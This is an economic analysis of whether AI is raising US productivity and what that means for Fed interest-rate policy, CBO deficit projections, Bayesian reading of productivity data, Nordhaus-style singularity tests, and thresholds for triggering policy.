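Monetary policy was also tighter when Greenspan waited. In the fall of 2026 the Fed's target was 3.75 to 4 percent. Subtracting underlying consumer price inflation of about 2.4 percent leaves a real rate of about 1.5 percent, half the real rate when Greenspan waited. By the Fed's preferred price index, which was rising 3.2 percent excluding food and energy, the real rate was only about 0.7 percent.

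Chicago Fed president Austan Goolsbee said in May that the right response depends on whether productivity growth is a surprise or already expected, according to Bloomberg Government's *Fed's Goolsbee Warns Against Front-Running Productivity Growth* (2026). If it's a surprise, costs fall before people start spending their future gains, and rates can be lower. If people expect it, they may spend the gains before the economy has produced them. "The bigger the hype, the more rates would need to rise," Goolsbee said in remarks carried by Kitco (2026).

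A Chicago Fed simulation treats faster productivity growth as a surprise by assuming that, even as productivity grows one percentage point a year faster than normal, people in every period expect growth to return to normal in the next. Real people would eventually notice that growth had stayed high. According to Reuters' *Fed's Williams* (2026), New York Fed president Williams said in May that expectations adjust only gradually, so a lasting acceleration may at first affect the economy like a temporary one. The case for patience is therefore strongest early in a boom, although that is also when officials have the least evidence of a boom.

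Axios' *Why an AI productivity boom could justify higher rates* (2026) finds that 2026 resembles 1999 more than 1995. Investors have bid up technology shares, and spending on data centers is well above its earlier trend. Professional forecasters' long-run expectations for productivity were still modest in early 2026, but investors and AI companies are doing much of the extra spending, so their expectations matter more for demand.

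Several other Fed officials reached conclusions close to Goolsbee's. In February Governor Michael Barr said that AI was unlikely to be a reason for lower rates, because businesses would borrow to invest in it and households, expecting higher wages, would save less (Fortune, 2026). Vice Chair Philip Jefferson has also argued that higher productivity could raise the natural rate, probably through investment, according to Continuum Economics' *Warsh, AI and Lower Policy Rate?*.

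Musalem compares the promise of AI to a "news shock," an announcement of more supply later that raises demand now. He recommends keeping rates high enough to restrain demand and lowering them if the gains arrive and inflation eases. His staff used a version of Kahn and Rich's model to estimate the chance that the economy was in a high-growth period, and put it at only 25 percent in the first quarter of 2026.

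Lower rates might also help cause a productivity boom by making it cheaper to invest in new technology. Musalem replies that counting on this requires faith in both the technology and the Fed's power to influence such investment. If investors came to doubt that inflation would return to target, they might demand higher long-term interest rates, which would reduce investment.

The evidence Greenspan relied on was mixed in 2026. Workers' share of nonfarm business output was at a record low, which means that prices had risen faster than unit labor costs over time. As in the 1990s, labor costs therefore didn't seem to be squeezing profits. But Greenspan was trying to explain why inflation stayed low while unemployment fell. In 2026 inflation was well above target, so there was no low inflation for productivity to explain. Productivity could still have been accelerating, since energy prices and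 other forces were raising inflation at the same time.

### Rates since September 2026

Warsh's committee has so far raised rates rather than cut them. On September 16 it raised its target rate by a quarter point, to between 3.75 and 4 percent. The vote was unanimous, and the increase was the first in three years, according to Roytburg (2026), in *The Fed just delivered a unanimous rate hike*. Warsh (2026), in *Transcript of Chairman Warsh’s Press Conference Opening Statement*, called productivity growth strong but said that inflation had been too high for too long. The Fed's preferred measure of overall consumer prices had probably risen about 3.6 percent in the year to August, compared with an inflation target of 2 percent.

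The committee left the rate unchanged in its latest decision, on October 28. Governor Lisa Cook and Cleveland Fed president Beth Hammack dissented because they wanted another increase (Gioino, 2026, *For the first time since 1992, a Fed governor and president dissented*). Warsh again described productivity growth as strong, but said the discussion had focused mainly on inflation.

On November 16 the Fed held a conference in San Francisco for a task force on jobs and productivity, one of five that Warsh had asked to recommend improvements to policymaking by the end of the year. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who co-leads the task force, predicted that AI's economic impact would disappoint both utopians and doomers. *Tech leaders tell Fed chairman Warsh how AI could transform the economy* (Brown, 2026) reports that Andreessen argued regulation and weak competition would slow change in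 health care, education and housing, which are among Americans' biggest expenses.

If Andreessen is right, the case for low rates is weaker. Investment in AI would still raise demand, but output would rise little in much of the economy. The danger would be greatest if investors were counting on gains in those slower industries too.

Executives at the conference were more optimistic. Max Levchin, who runs the lending company Affirm, said AI had made its engineers five times as productive and cut the cost of developing new features by 80 percent. These are nearly the same claim, since an engineer who builds five times as many features costs 80 percent less per feature. Erik Wexler, the head of the health system Providence, said AI transcription saved some physicians two to four hours of paperwork a day, which suggests that regulated industries can also benefit. Such reports, like the stories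 Greenspan heard from manufacturers in 1992, can reveal a change before the statistics do, but they don't show how much of the economy has changed.

Warsh told the conference that AI "could supercharge idea generation" and sustain growth well above its long-run average. He also warned of job losses and of a fall in the stock market if AI investments don't pay off. He did not mention inflation, although many of his colleagues blame data-center construction for faster price increases, according to the Associated Press' *U.S. Fed chairman Warsh grapples with AI’s potential economic impact* (2026). Inflation had accelerated again in October, and many members of the rate-setting committee had signaled support for further rate increases, including one at the December meeting.

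## What early readings did to budget projections

Budget forecasters must assume a growth rate for the next ten years, and Congress may pass lasting tax cuts or spending programs based on it, whereas the Fed can change a mistaken interest rate at its next meeting. In January 2001 the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), Congress's nonpartisan forecaster, projected surpluses of $5.6 trillion over the next decade, partly because it expected most of the productivity boom to continue. Instead the government ran deficits totaling about $6.2 trillion. Slower productivity growth explains only a small part of the difference.

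### From output per hour to the deficit

CBO's budget projections begin with potential output. *The Budget and Economic Outlook*, published in January 2001, used growth accounting to project that nonfarm business output would grow 3.8 percent a year over 2001–11. Hours worked contributed 0.8 percentage points, capital 1.6 and total factor productivity 1.5 (the figures don't sum exactly because of rounding). CBO expected hours to grow 1.1 percent a year, which left labor productivity growth of 2.7 percent. Slower growth in the rest of the economy brought potential GDP growth down to 3.3 percent.

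CBO next divides the income from this output into wages, profits and other categories, because the government taxes them differently. It then estimates revenue and spending. Any shortfall adds to federal debt, and interest on that debt adds to later deficits.

CBO also calculated the effect of GDP growing 0.1 percentage points a year more slowly than it projected.

| Fiscal year | Lost revenue, $ billion | Extra interest, $ billion | Smaller surplus, $ billion |
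|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 3 | less than 0.5 | 4 |
| 2005 | 13 | 2 | 14 |
| 2008 | 25 | 6 | 30 |
| 2011 | 40 | 14 | 54 |
| Total, 2002–11 | 196 | about 49 | 244 |

By 2011, GDP would be about 1.1 percent, or nearly $190 billion, lower. The government expected to collect about a fifth of GDP in taxes, so it would lose roughly $40 billion in revenue that year. The cost starts small and grows, with more than a fifth of the ten-year total falling in the last year.

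### The surplus projected in 2001

CBO raised its estimate of trend productivity growth from 1.2 percent a year in early 1997 to 2.7 percent in 2001. Over the same four years, it raised its ten-year projection of GDP growth from 2.1 to 3.0 percent. About 0.3 percentage points of that increase came from the revised accounts of 1999, which counted software as output.

The last increase also came partly from a change in method. In July 2000 CBO projected GDP growth of 2.7 percent. It then gave computers more weight in its measure of capital, as other forecasters already did. This change, revised investment data and higher projected investment raised the growth projection to 3.0 percent. Improvements in the economic outlook added about $800 billion to projected revenue for 2001–10, although the economy was visibly slowing at the time.

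Part of the measured acceleration should have added little to federal revenue. In 1993 and 1994 the Bureau of Economic Analysis adopted new price indexes for doctors' and hospital services, which rose more slowly than the old ones, but it didn't apply them to earlier years. CBO estimated that this and similar changes accounted for 0.1 percentage points of the 0.4-point rise in TFP growth after 1995, and it included the effect in its projections. That made sense for projecting official GDP, but the government taxes income in dollars, which lower measured inflation doesn't raise.

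CBO expected the annual surplus to grow from $281 billion in 2001 to $889 billion in 2011. It projected that by 2006 the government could pay off all the debt available for redemption. CBO warned that these projections relied on "very limited information about just a few years' increased growth of productivity," and it published two alternatives. In the optimistic one, productivity grew 3.2 percent a year and the ten-year surplus reached $8.9 trillion. In the pessimistic one, productivity growth returned to its 1974–95 rate of 1.5 percent, income taxes fell as a share of income, health spending grew faster, and the ten-year surplus was $1.6 trillion.

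GDP growth in the pessimistic case was about 0.8 percentage points a year lower than in the main projection. At $244 billion for each 0.1 percentage point, slower growth accounts for about $2 trillion of the $4 trillion difference. If the productivity boom had ended immediately and nothing else had changed, the surplus would still have been about $3.6 trillion.

### Where the surplus went

Much else changed too. CBO (2011) divided the $11.8 trillion swing from projected surpluses to deficits into the effects of new laws and the effects of everything else.

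| Cause | Effect on 2002–11 total, $ trillion |
|---|---|
| Tax cuts and other revenue laws | 2.8 |
| Spending laws | 4.3 |
| Interest on the cost of these laws | 1.4 |
| Economic and technical changes | 3.3 |
| Total | 11.8 |

New laws account for 72 percent of the swing. CBO calls the accounting "only a very rough approximation," because it uses the cost estimated for each law when Congress passed it. The 2008 rescue program for banks and other companies, for example, is counted at $189 billion, although CBO later put its cost at $19 billion. The 2011 figures were also still projections.

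The $3.3 trillion of economic and technical changes includes the effects of recessions, the stock market and many other things besides productivity. CBO doesn't separate these effects, but the early losses were too large for a productivity slowdown to explain. Economic and technical changes lowered revenue by $308 billion in 2002 and $381 billion in 2003. Even if GDP growth had immediately dropped by 1.2 points, the full difference between CBO's productivity assumption and the old trend, the 2002 loss would have been only about $36 billion. Productivity was actually growing about 3.5 percent a year at the time, faster than CBO had assumed.

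The 2001 recession explains some of the early loss. In January 2001 CBO had estimated that a mild recession would reduce the 2002 surplus by about $65 billion. Most of the rest probably came from the stock market. Between 1994 and 2000, personal income taxes had risen from 11.5 to 14.5 percent of taxable personal income, helped by large capital gains and rapid income growth among people in the highest tax brackets. CBO thought investors would keep paying tax on their accumulated gains for several more years and projected a further rise to 15.5 percent by 2011. Technology shares then collapsed. Hopes for productivity had helped raise share prices, so the forecast of stock-market revenue was partly linked to the productivity forecast, although the revenue disappeared while productivity was still growing rapidly.

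By 2007, economic and technical changes were costing the budget only $11 billion a year. Productivity had grown faster than CBO expected until 2004 and more slowly afterward, so by a rough calculation output per hour was almost exactly what CBO had projected. Other errors must also have offset one another for the total to be so small.

The losses returned with the financial crisis, averaging $640 billion a year in 2009–11. If productivity grew 1.5 percent a year after 2007, output per hour in 2011 was about 4 percent below CBO's path. Since nonfarm business is about three-quarters of the economy, that would have lowered GDP by about 3 percent and revenue by roughly $110 billion. This was about a sixth of that year's $700 billion economic and technical revenue shortfall. The slowdown after 2004 came too late to cause larger losses within the ten years, but its cost kept growing afterward.

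A better argument for blaming the productivity forecast is that it encouraged the tax cuts. Congress cut taxes in June 2001, five months after CBO published its projection. By January 2002 the projected ten-year surplus had fallen from $5.6 trillion to $1.6 trillion, and CBO (2002) attributed about 60 percent of the decline to legislation. The June tax cut alone accounted for 41 percent of the decline, according to *The New CBO Projections* from the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities (CBPP), a left-leaning think tank. If Congress would have passed a smaller cut after a more modest forecast, the forecast is also responsible for part of the legislation's cost, but CBO's accounting can't show how much.

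### The AI adjustment of 2026

The budget was in far worse condition when CBO first included AI in its projections. In its February 2026 baseline, CBO (2026) projected a deficit of $1.9 trillion for the year, rising to $3.1 trillion in 2036, with debt growing from 101 to 120 percent of GDP. It expected productivity to grow faster as more of the economy adopted generative AI, and listed this among the forces that would support economic growth in 2027 and 2028 while lower immigration made the labor force grow more slowly.

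The Congressional Budget Office's (CBO) adjustment for AI is small. *The Congressional Budget Office's Updated Projections*, from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), puts it at 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth a year over 2026–36. Third Way's *How Will AI Impact the Federal Budget* describes it as an addition to total factor productivity growth from both investment in AI and its use. The adjustment would raise output by about 1 percent by the end of the period. AEI contrasts CBO's projection of 1.8 percent annual GDP growth with the Trump administration's 3.0 percent, a difference 12 times as large as the AI adjustment.

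In *How Changes in Economic Conditions Might Affect the Federal Budget* (2024), CBO estimated that productivity growth 0.1 percentage points a year below its forecast would add $304 billion to deficits over 2025–34, including $71 billion in the last year. The effect is roughly symmetrical, so by this rule of thumb the AI adjustment reduces projected deficits by something like $300 billion over ten years, a little over 1 percent of the $24.4 trillion in deficits that CBO projects for 2027–36 in the 2026 edition.

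Even this gain could disappear if faster growth raised interest rates. In *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026), CBO expects rates to stay above their average of the past decade, partly because of higher debt and faster productivity growth. Under the 2024 rules, raising interest rates by 0.1 percentage points would add $324 billion to deficits, slightly more than the same increase in productivity growth would save. If interest rates rose as much as growth, the budget would gain almost nothing, unless CBO's productivity estimate already allows for some of the rise in rates.

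Interest rates are also a more immediate problem for the projection. CBO expected the federal funds rate to fall to 3.4 percent by the fourth quarter of 2026, but the Fed raised its target range to 3.75–4 percent in September.

### What a reversal would cost

In his CSIS article, Luck warns of much larger sums. He estimates that the government would have to borrow an additional $1.1 trillion over ten years if half of the recent slowdown in labor input growth reversed as hiring returned to normal. If all of the productivity pickup that came from that slowdown proved temporary, the additional borrowing would be $2.2 trillion.

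Both estimates apply CBO's rule of about $300 billion for each 0.1 points of annual productivity growth, so $1.1 trillion corresponds to growth about 0.37 points a year below the forecast, and $2.2 trillion to a shortfall of about 0.73 points. The larger shortfall is about two-thirds of the increase in productivity growth that Luck measures, from 1.3 percent a year in 2013–19 to 2.4 percent since 2022. It is also close to the 0.8 points that slower growth in labor input adds to measured TFP growth in his accounting.

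The estimates are much larger than the AI adjustment because they cover the whole pickup. If AI added nothing to productivity and the rest of CBO's forecast was right, the error would be about $300 billion.

The error would reach $2.2 trillion only if CBO had built all the temporary gains into its baseline, and it seems to have included only some of them. CBO projects potential GDP growth of about 1.9 percent a year through 2036. Since it expects the labor force to grow slowly, it must expect output per worker to grow less than 1.9 percent. Subtracting 0.73 points would leave growth in output per worker below 1.2 percent a year, slower than the 1.4 percent that CBO estimated in 2001 for 1982–95. Growth could fall that low, but the end of the recent pickup would not be enough to cause it.

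Luck's calculation also omits changes in hours worked. CBO's rule assumes that productivity slows while the labor force grows as projected, so output falls short by the full amount. But if productivity slows because employers are hiring again, the new employees add output and pay taxes. CBO estimated in 2024 that each 0.1 points of labor force growth was worth $142 billion over ten years. If hours grew half a point a year faster than projected, the extra work would recover roughly $700 billion of the $2.2 trillion. The recovery would be smaller if an aging population and low immigration left few people to hire.

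### The cost of leaving AI out

Luck is right that the productivity data don't yet prove an AI boom, but zero isn't necessarily the best forecast of AI's effect on growth. CBO has described its baseline as the middle of the range of possible outcomes, so it can include effects that the data haven't yet confirmed. Suppose a forecaster sees a 40 percent chance that AI adds nothing to annual growth over the next decade, a 40 percent chance that it adds 0.1 percentage points, and a 20 percent chance that it adds 0.5. The middle outcome is 0.1 points and the average is 0.14. A forecaster with these views could still think that AI probably explains little of the productivity pickup since 2022.

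CBO has also been too pessimistic in the past. Its forecasts from 1996 through 1999 each underestimated the following year's revenue by more than 5 percent, even after adjusting for new laws. It attributed the errors to its failure to foresee faster trend growth, the stock market boom and the growing concentration of income among people taxed at high rates. If AI eventually adds half a point a year to productivity growth, a baseline that omits it will overstate ten-year deficits by about $1.5 trillion, not counting any effect on interest rates. Congress might then raise taxes or cut programs more than necessary.

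An allowance of 0.1 points looks cautious next to the studies of firms, which suggest that AI may have added a few tenths of a point in 2025. But CBO estimates trend productivity growth partly from recent data, so if AI has already raised those figures, a separate adjustment could count some of the same gain twice. The revenue from any gain will also depend on who receives it. Wages are subject to payroll taxes as well as income tax, so a gain that went mostly to company profits could bring in less than CBO's rule of thumb implies.

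## How much a productivity figure should change a forecast about AI

Anyone forecasting AI's effect on the economy already has some view of it, and Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a new figure should shift that view:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the figure if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the other is true. When the ratio is close to one, the figure is about as likely either way and should hardly change anyone's mind.

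### One year of data, then three

Suppose a forecaster thinks that trend productivity growth is either 1.5 percent a year, as in 2007–19, or 2.5 percent, and gives the higher rate a 20 percent chance. The Bureau of Labor Statistics then reports growth of 2.4 percent over the four quarters to the third quarter of 2026. If annualized quarterly growth has a standard deviation of 3 points, four-quarter growth has one of 3/√4, or 1.5 points. With bell-shaped noise, the likelihood ratio is

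exp[((2.4 − 1.5)² − (2.4 − 2.5)²) ÷ (2 × 1.5²)] = exp(0.80 ÷ 4.5) ≈ 1.2.

The odds of the higher trend rise from 0.25 to 0.30, and its probability from 20 to 23 percent. The increase is small because the data are noisy. Growth of 2.4 percent is almost exactly the growth expected under the higher trend, but with this much noise, a trend of 1.5 percent would also produce growth of 2.4 percent or more in over a quarter of all years.

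The bureau's first estimate for the same four quarters, 2.1 percent, would have raised the probability to only 21 percent. Later revisions could change the growth figure again, and if they are as large as those of the 1990s, the 23 percent probability should be closer to 22 percent. Productivity would have to grow 5.1 percent in a single year to make the two trends equally likely, which is faster than it grew in the surge of 2001–03.

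More years of data help, but only modestly. Productivity grew 2.1, 2.9 and 2.2 percent in 2023, 2024 and 2025. If the noise is independent across years, the forecaster can multiply the three likelihood ratios (1.05 × 1.49 × 1.09 ≈ 1.7), which raises the probability from 20 to 30 percent. But a long recovery could have raised growth in all three years. If the noise in any two of the years has a correlation of 0.5, the probability rises only to 25 percent.

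The choice of starting year matters even more. Productivity fell 1.5 percent in 2022, and including that year would cut the probability to 8 percent. A forecaster who thinks the trend rose at the end of 2022 can reasonably leave 2022 out, but should then discount any rebound in 2023.

### From a higher trend to AI

Crediting AI takes another step:

probability of an AI-driven rise = probability of a higher trend × probability that AI is the main cause, if the trend is higher.

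If the forecaster puts the last of these at 50 percent, the three years of data raise the probability of an AI-driven rise from 10 percent to 15 percent. All of the increase comes from the first factor. The national figures can't help the forecaster choose between a boom caused by AI and one caused by new businesses if both would produce the same figures.

Timing can. If the forecaster notices that the pickup began before ChatGPT, and so cuts the 50 percent to 25, the probability of an AI-driven rise falls to 7.5 percent, lower than before any of the data arrived. Good productivity figures can therefore accompany a weaker case for AI. (AI could still be adding a few tenths of a point to growth while other sources fade, which this calculation doesn't count as a higher trend.)

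### What weak figures would show

By the same arithmetic, productivity growth of only 1.4 percent over the latest four quarters would have lowered the probability of the higher trend from 20 to 16 percent.

A weak productivity figure is even poorer evidence about what AI systems can do. Suppose someone sees a 50 percent chance that AI can already do a large share of office work, but expects slow adoption to limit its contribution to this year's growth to 0.3 percentage points even if it can. Growth of 1.4 percent should lower that probability to about 49 percent.

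In 2026 the gap between AI's ability and its economic effect was very wide. Carollo and colleagues, economists at the Fed, found that AI's effects on aggregate productivity had so far been small. The same paper cites the resolution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, as an example of AI speeding up research. A proof has no market price, so the national accounts record at most what it cost to produce. Any larger benefit won't appear in them until someone uses the mathematics to make something.

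Ordinary work has its own bottlenecks. Imas points out that a programmer who writes code twice as fast must still attend meetings and wait for colleagues to review it. If writing code takes 30 percent of the week, doubling its speed saves 15 percent of the programmer's time and raises output by at most 18 percent. Computer and mathematical occupations account for 7.6 percent of US employment. If everyone in those occupations made that gain, national output per hour would see a one-time rise of about 1.3 percent, or somewhat more given their high pay.

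Weak productivity figures would become more informative if they continued after most firms had adopted AI and had time to reorganize, because slow adoption could no longer explain them.

### Faster and more specific indicators

Other indicators are published sooner than national productivity figures or are more closely tied to AI, but most of them measure something less directly related to output per hour.

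| Indicator | Delay | Specific to AI? | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | Days to weeks | Yes | Favor tidy tasks that are easy to score |
| Adoption surveys | Weeks to months | Yes | Count light use and heavy use alike |
| Controlled trials of time saved | Months to years | Yes | Cover narrow tasks, often with outdated tools |
| Prices of AI services | Almost none | Yes | Also reflect shortages, subsidies and profit margins |
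| Payroll records | One or two months | Partly | Also reflect remote work and interest rates |
| Corporate profits | Weeks | Only for AI suppliers | Miss gains that competition passes to customers |
| Industry productivity | About 11 months after the year ends | Partly | Noisy, and includes other causes |

Capability tests are the fastest way to learn what AI can do, but they cover the economy unevenly. Imas describes research that matched 43 sets of tests for AI agents to occupations. Managers do 88 percent of their work digitally, but management made up 1.4 percent of what the tests covered. High scores in programming are therefore weak evidence about most other jobs.

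Adoption surveys at least show whether anyone is using the technology. In Canada, the share of businesses using AI to produce goods or services rose from 6.1 percent in the second quarter of 2024 to 19.2 percent two years later, according to figures in Agyekum's *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* (2026). Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) reports that use among individual workers has generally risen but that some recent workplace surveys show a decline.

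Trials are the best evidence that AI caused a gain. In a Swedish trial with nearly 106,000 women, AI cut radiologists' readings of breast scans by 44 percent, while the number of cancers found rose 29 percent. But AI doesn't produce such gains in every kind of work. In a trial with 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs, an AI business assistant had no significant average effect on revenue or profit, though stronger businesses improved and weaker ones did worse.

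Falling prices for AI services are a sign of progress, as falling chip prices were in the 1990s. Carollo and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms make models three times as efficient each year, which would cut the cost of a given task by two-thirds if developers passed on the whole saving. But they also report rising prices for memory chips, which are in short supply, and for software, perhaps partly because it now includes AI features. An analyst who ignored the shortages or the new features would underestimate the progress.

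The payroll data are useful because they arrive quickly. The Stanford lab tracks 25,000 firms that use the payroll company ADP. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI has fallen 3.8 percent a year since ChatGPT appeared, while employment in the least exposed has grown 2.0 percent a year. The gap is much smaller across all ages, with employment growing 1.1 percent a year in the most exposed occupations and 2.0 percent in the least exposed. The firms aren't a representative sample, and the lab cites a rival study in which exposure to remote work explains a similar decline in junior hiring. Even if AI did cause the decline, the data would not show how much output had changed.

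Fortune (2026) reported that in February 2026 the economist Torsten Slok saw no sign of AI in the profit margins or earnings forecasts of S&P 500 companies outside the seven largest technology firms. That is some evidence against large gains among companies that buy AI, but if competing firms all cut their costs, they may have to cut prices too, leaving margins unchanged. Suppliers' revenue, on the other hand, can overstate the gains. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026) reports that the chip designer Nvidia earned $75.2 billion from data centers in one quarter, which shows only that its customers expect AI to be profitable. The paper also finds that in parts of the industry investment has grown faster than revenue.

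Industry productivity figures are slow to arrive and noisy, but they measure output, and they can change a forecaster's estimate of whether AI is causing faster productivity growth. The evidence would be most persuasive if growth sped up in industries after they adopted AI, by amounts consistent with trials of AI on their main tasks.

### Nordhaus's tests for a singularity

Some people expect far more from AI than an extra point of growth. William Nordhaus, a Yale economist and Nobel laureate, examined the idea that growth will keep getting faster until it becomes explosive. Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, modeled an economy that produces output with labor and "information capital", meaning computers and software:

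output growth = s × (growth of information capital + growth of its productivity) + (1 − s) × growth of labor,

where s is capital's share of income. What happens depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily firms replace labor with capital as capital gets cheaper. If it is below one, spending on computers falls as a share of the total even as they improve. The share s shrinks toward zero, and slow-growing labor limits the economy however good computers become.

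If the elasticity is above one, firms buy so much more computing as it gets cheaper that s rises toward one. Output then depends almost entirely on capital, and some of that output is used to make more capital. Because each unit of capital also keeps getting more productive, growth speeds up every year. In a simulation with an elasticity of 1.25, a fixed labor force and capital productivity rising 10 percent a year, growth became explosive after about 70 years. Wage growth did too, though workers received a share of income that shrank toward zero.

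Nordhaus derived tests from this model, added one for measurement error, and applied them to US data up to about 2015. The dates in the table show when growth would pass 20 percent a year, Nordhaus's definition of a singularity, if the trend continued.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | Result | Projected date |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution above one | Ambiguous (close to one) | None |
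| Rising productivity growth | No | None |
| Rising capital share of income | Yes, by about 0.5 points a year since 2000 | About 2100 |
| Capital growing ever faster relative to output | No | None |
| Rising share of information capital in all capital | Yes | More than a century away |
| Faster TFP growth outside IT, where uncounted gains from IT should appear | No | None |

Nordhaus's tests support the conclusion that the singularity had not visibly begun, which is narrower than his own conclusion that it was not near. A straight-line projection is a poor way to date a process that is supposed to accelerate, so the singularity could come much earlier than projected. The positive results are also weak evidence that it will come at all, because capital's share can rise for other reasons, such as housing costs or measurement error. Nordhaus noted that productivity growth can likewise speed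 up for many reasons.

The result of the capital-share test has hardly changed since, after a decade of rapid progress in AI. Even with workers' share of nonfarm business output at its record low, capital's share is only 47.3 percent. At Nordhaus's rate of 0.47 points a year, capital's share would take about 70 years, until close to 2100 still, to reach 80 percent, the level at which growth passed 20 percent a year in the simulation.

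Later theory also weakens the first test, because an elasticity of substitution below one between capital and labor may not rule out a singularity. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models machines that improve by accumulating data. In that model, growth can become explosive even if capital and labor are poor substitutes today, because the data eventually make machines good enough to replace people within each task.

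### The 2026 update

Stanford economists have turned Nordhaus's tests into a tracker that they update monthly (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, *Tracking the economic singularity*, 2026). They kept his tests for productivity growth, capital's share and information capital. They dropped the elasticity and uncounted productivity because both are hard to measure regularly, and the capital-output ratio because it could move in either direction. They added output growth, real interest rates, energy use and the share of each dollar spent on electronics that goes to owners of capital anywhere in the supply chain. If that share approached 100 percent, machines would be making machines with almost no human labor.

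In May 2026, seven of the 12 indicators showed no evidence of a transformation, three showed mild evidence and two showed strong evidence. By July, six showed no evidence, four mild evidence and two strong evidence. Growth in output, labor productivity and total factor productivity were still among those showing no evidence, and the lab saw no decisive evidence of a transformation overall.

To classify each indicator, the lab simulates the range of values it might have taken after 2019 if its trend had stayed flat from 2010. A value above 80 percent of the simulations counts as mild evidence, and one above 95 percent as strong. By chance, two or three of the 12 indicators would show at least mild evidence. Six did, but several of them measure closely related things. Because the simulations assume flat trends, an indicator that was already rising before generative AI can count as evidence.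 Both strong results, for capital's share and for software and research as a share of business assets, continue old upward trends.

Interest rates are an awkward addition because predictions disagree about which way they would move. The lab expects them to rise before a singularity, because capital would earn more and people expecting to be rich would save less. In Nordhaus's 2017 paper, they fall to zero. The lab's prediction seems to fit Nordhaus's own model better, since each unit of capital in that model produces more and more, but economists should settle the direction before they rely on the test.

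To distinguish a singularity from a one-time gain, analysts need to watch how growth changes after adoption.

| | One-time gain | Lasting rise in growth | Singularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| National productivity growth | Rises, then returns to its old rate | Rises to a new, steady rate | Keeps rising |
| Gains at firms that adopted early | Level off | Continue at a steady pace | Get larger each year |
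| Capital's share of income | Settles | May not change | Approaches 100 percent |

National growth figures alone can't distinguish these cases early on, but data from firms that adopted AI early could do so sooner. Agyekum has designed a method to test whether those firms' gains level off, but has so far used it only on simulated data for 20,000 businesses. Frequent new models complicate such a test because a firm whose gains keep growing may be getting a series of one-time improvements, which could look like lasting growth for as long as the models keep improving.

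### Waiting for proof or acting early

In July 2026 more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, signed a statement urging preparation for an economic transformation that could be larger than the Industrial Revolution. Anton Korinek, an organizer of the statement and an economist on leave at Anthropic, argued in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) that "waiting for certainty means arriving too late." According to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026), John Cochrane of the Hoover Institution objected that the statement asked policymakers to act "before they have any idea what they're doing," and was glad that nobody had tried to steer the development of the steam engine.

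Part of the disagreement is about what acting means. A policy is worth adopting when

probability that it will be needed × loss it would then prevent > cost of the policy.

A program that costs $1 billion and would prevent a $10 billion loss is worthwhile if the chance of that loss is above 10 percent. If the latest productivity figure raises a forecaster's estimate from 20 to 23 percent, the forecaster would favor the program either way. The figure changes the decision only for policies that break even between 20 and 23 percent. Cochrane's objection is strongest against policies that are expensive or hard to reverse, such as directing what kind of AI companies may build, and much weaker against collecting data or drawing up plans. Luck, whose CSIS article warns against budgeting for an AI boom, still supports the AI DATA Act, a bipartisan Senate bill that would expand federal data collection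 on AI.

Different risks also require different signals. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends that governments test AI systems for security risks before their release, when there are no economic effects to measure. Policies on jobs and training can respond to measured changes in employment, wages and productivity. But the report warns that if governments wait for job losses before they build support programs, workers will have no protection when they need it most. A government could do both by setting up a program early and starting payments only when the data show they are needed.

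Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes expanded unemployment insurance and help for particular industries at one level of disruption, and considers a basic income or public investment funds if unemployment reaches unprecedented levels. A graded plan like this depends on choosing the right measure. In a scenario from the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit, AI leaves more people with unstable incomes or too little work without raising the headline unemployment rate, so measures triggered by that rate would never take effect.

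Productivity growth would also be a poor trigger for policy changes. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) considers scenarios that combine faster productivity growth with job losses, greater inequality or a larger share of income for capital. Each scenario calls for different policies, but several have, or could have, the same rate of productivity growth.

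A policy trigger based on productivity growth would also be unreliable. Suppose a government decides to act when four-quarter productivity growth exceeds 3 percent. Under the forecaster's assumptions, a trend of 1.5 percent would set off the trigger about 16 percent of the time, while a trend of 2.5 percent would fail to set it off 63 percent of the time. Requiring a three-year average above 2.5 percent instead would lower these error rates only to 12 and 50 percent. A lower threshold would miss fewer real accelerations but cause more false alarms.

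Even so, it helps to fix thresholds in advance. Believers in an AI boom can explain weak figures as the early part of a J-curve, and skeptics can explain strong ones as a cyclical rebound. Both will find it harder to reinterpret the result if they have written down what would change their minds. They need to specify the data series, the period, which release of the data they will use, and how they would change their forecast. The choice of release matters because four-quarter growth would have missed a 2.25 percent threshold in the November 2026 data but met it in the December revision.

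Fixed thresholds also go out of date. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which discusses rules for AI developers, calls thresholds imperfect but often necessary, and recommends a way to change both the measure and the threshold value. Governments can schedule reviews of their thresholds before the data arrive, so that nobody moves a threshold just because the latest figure has crossed it.
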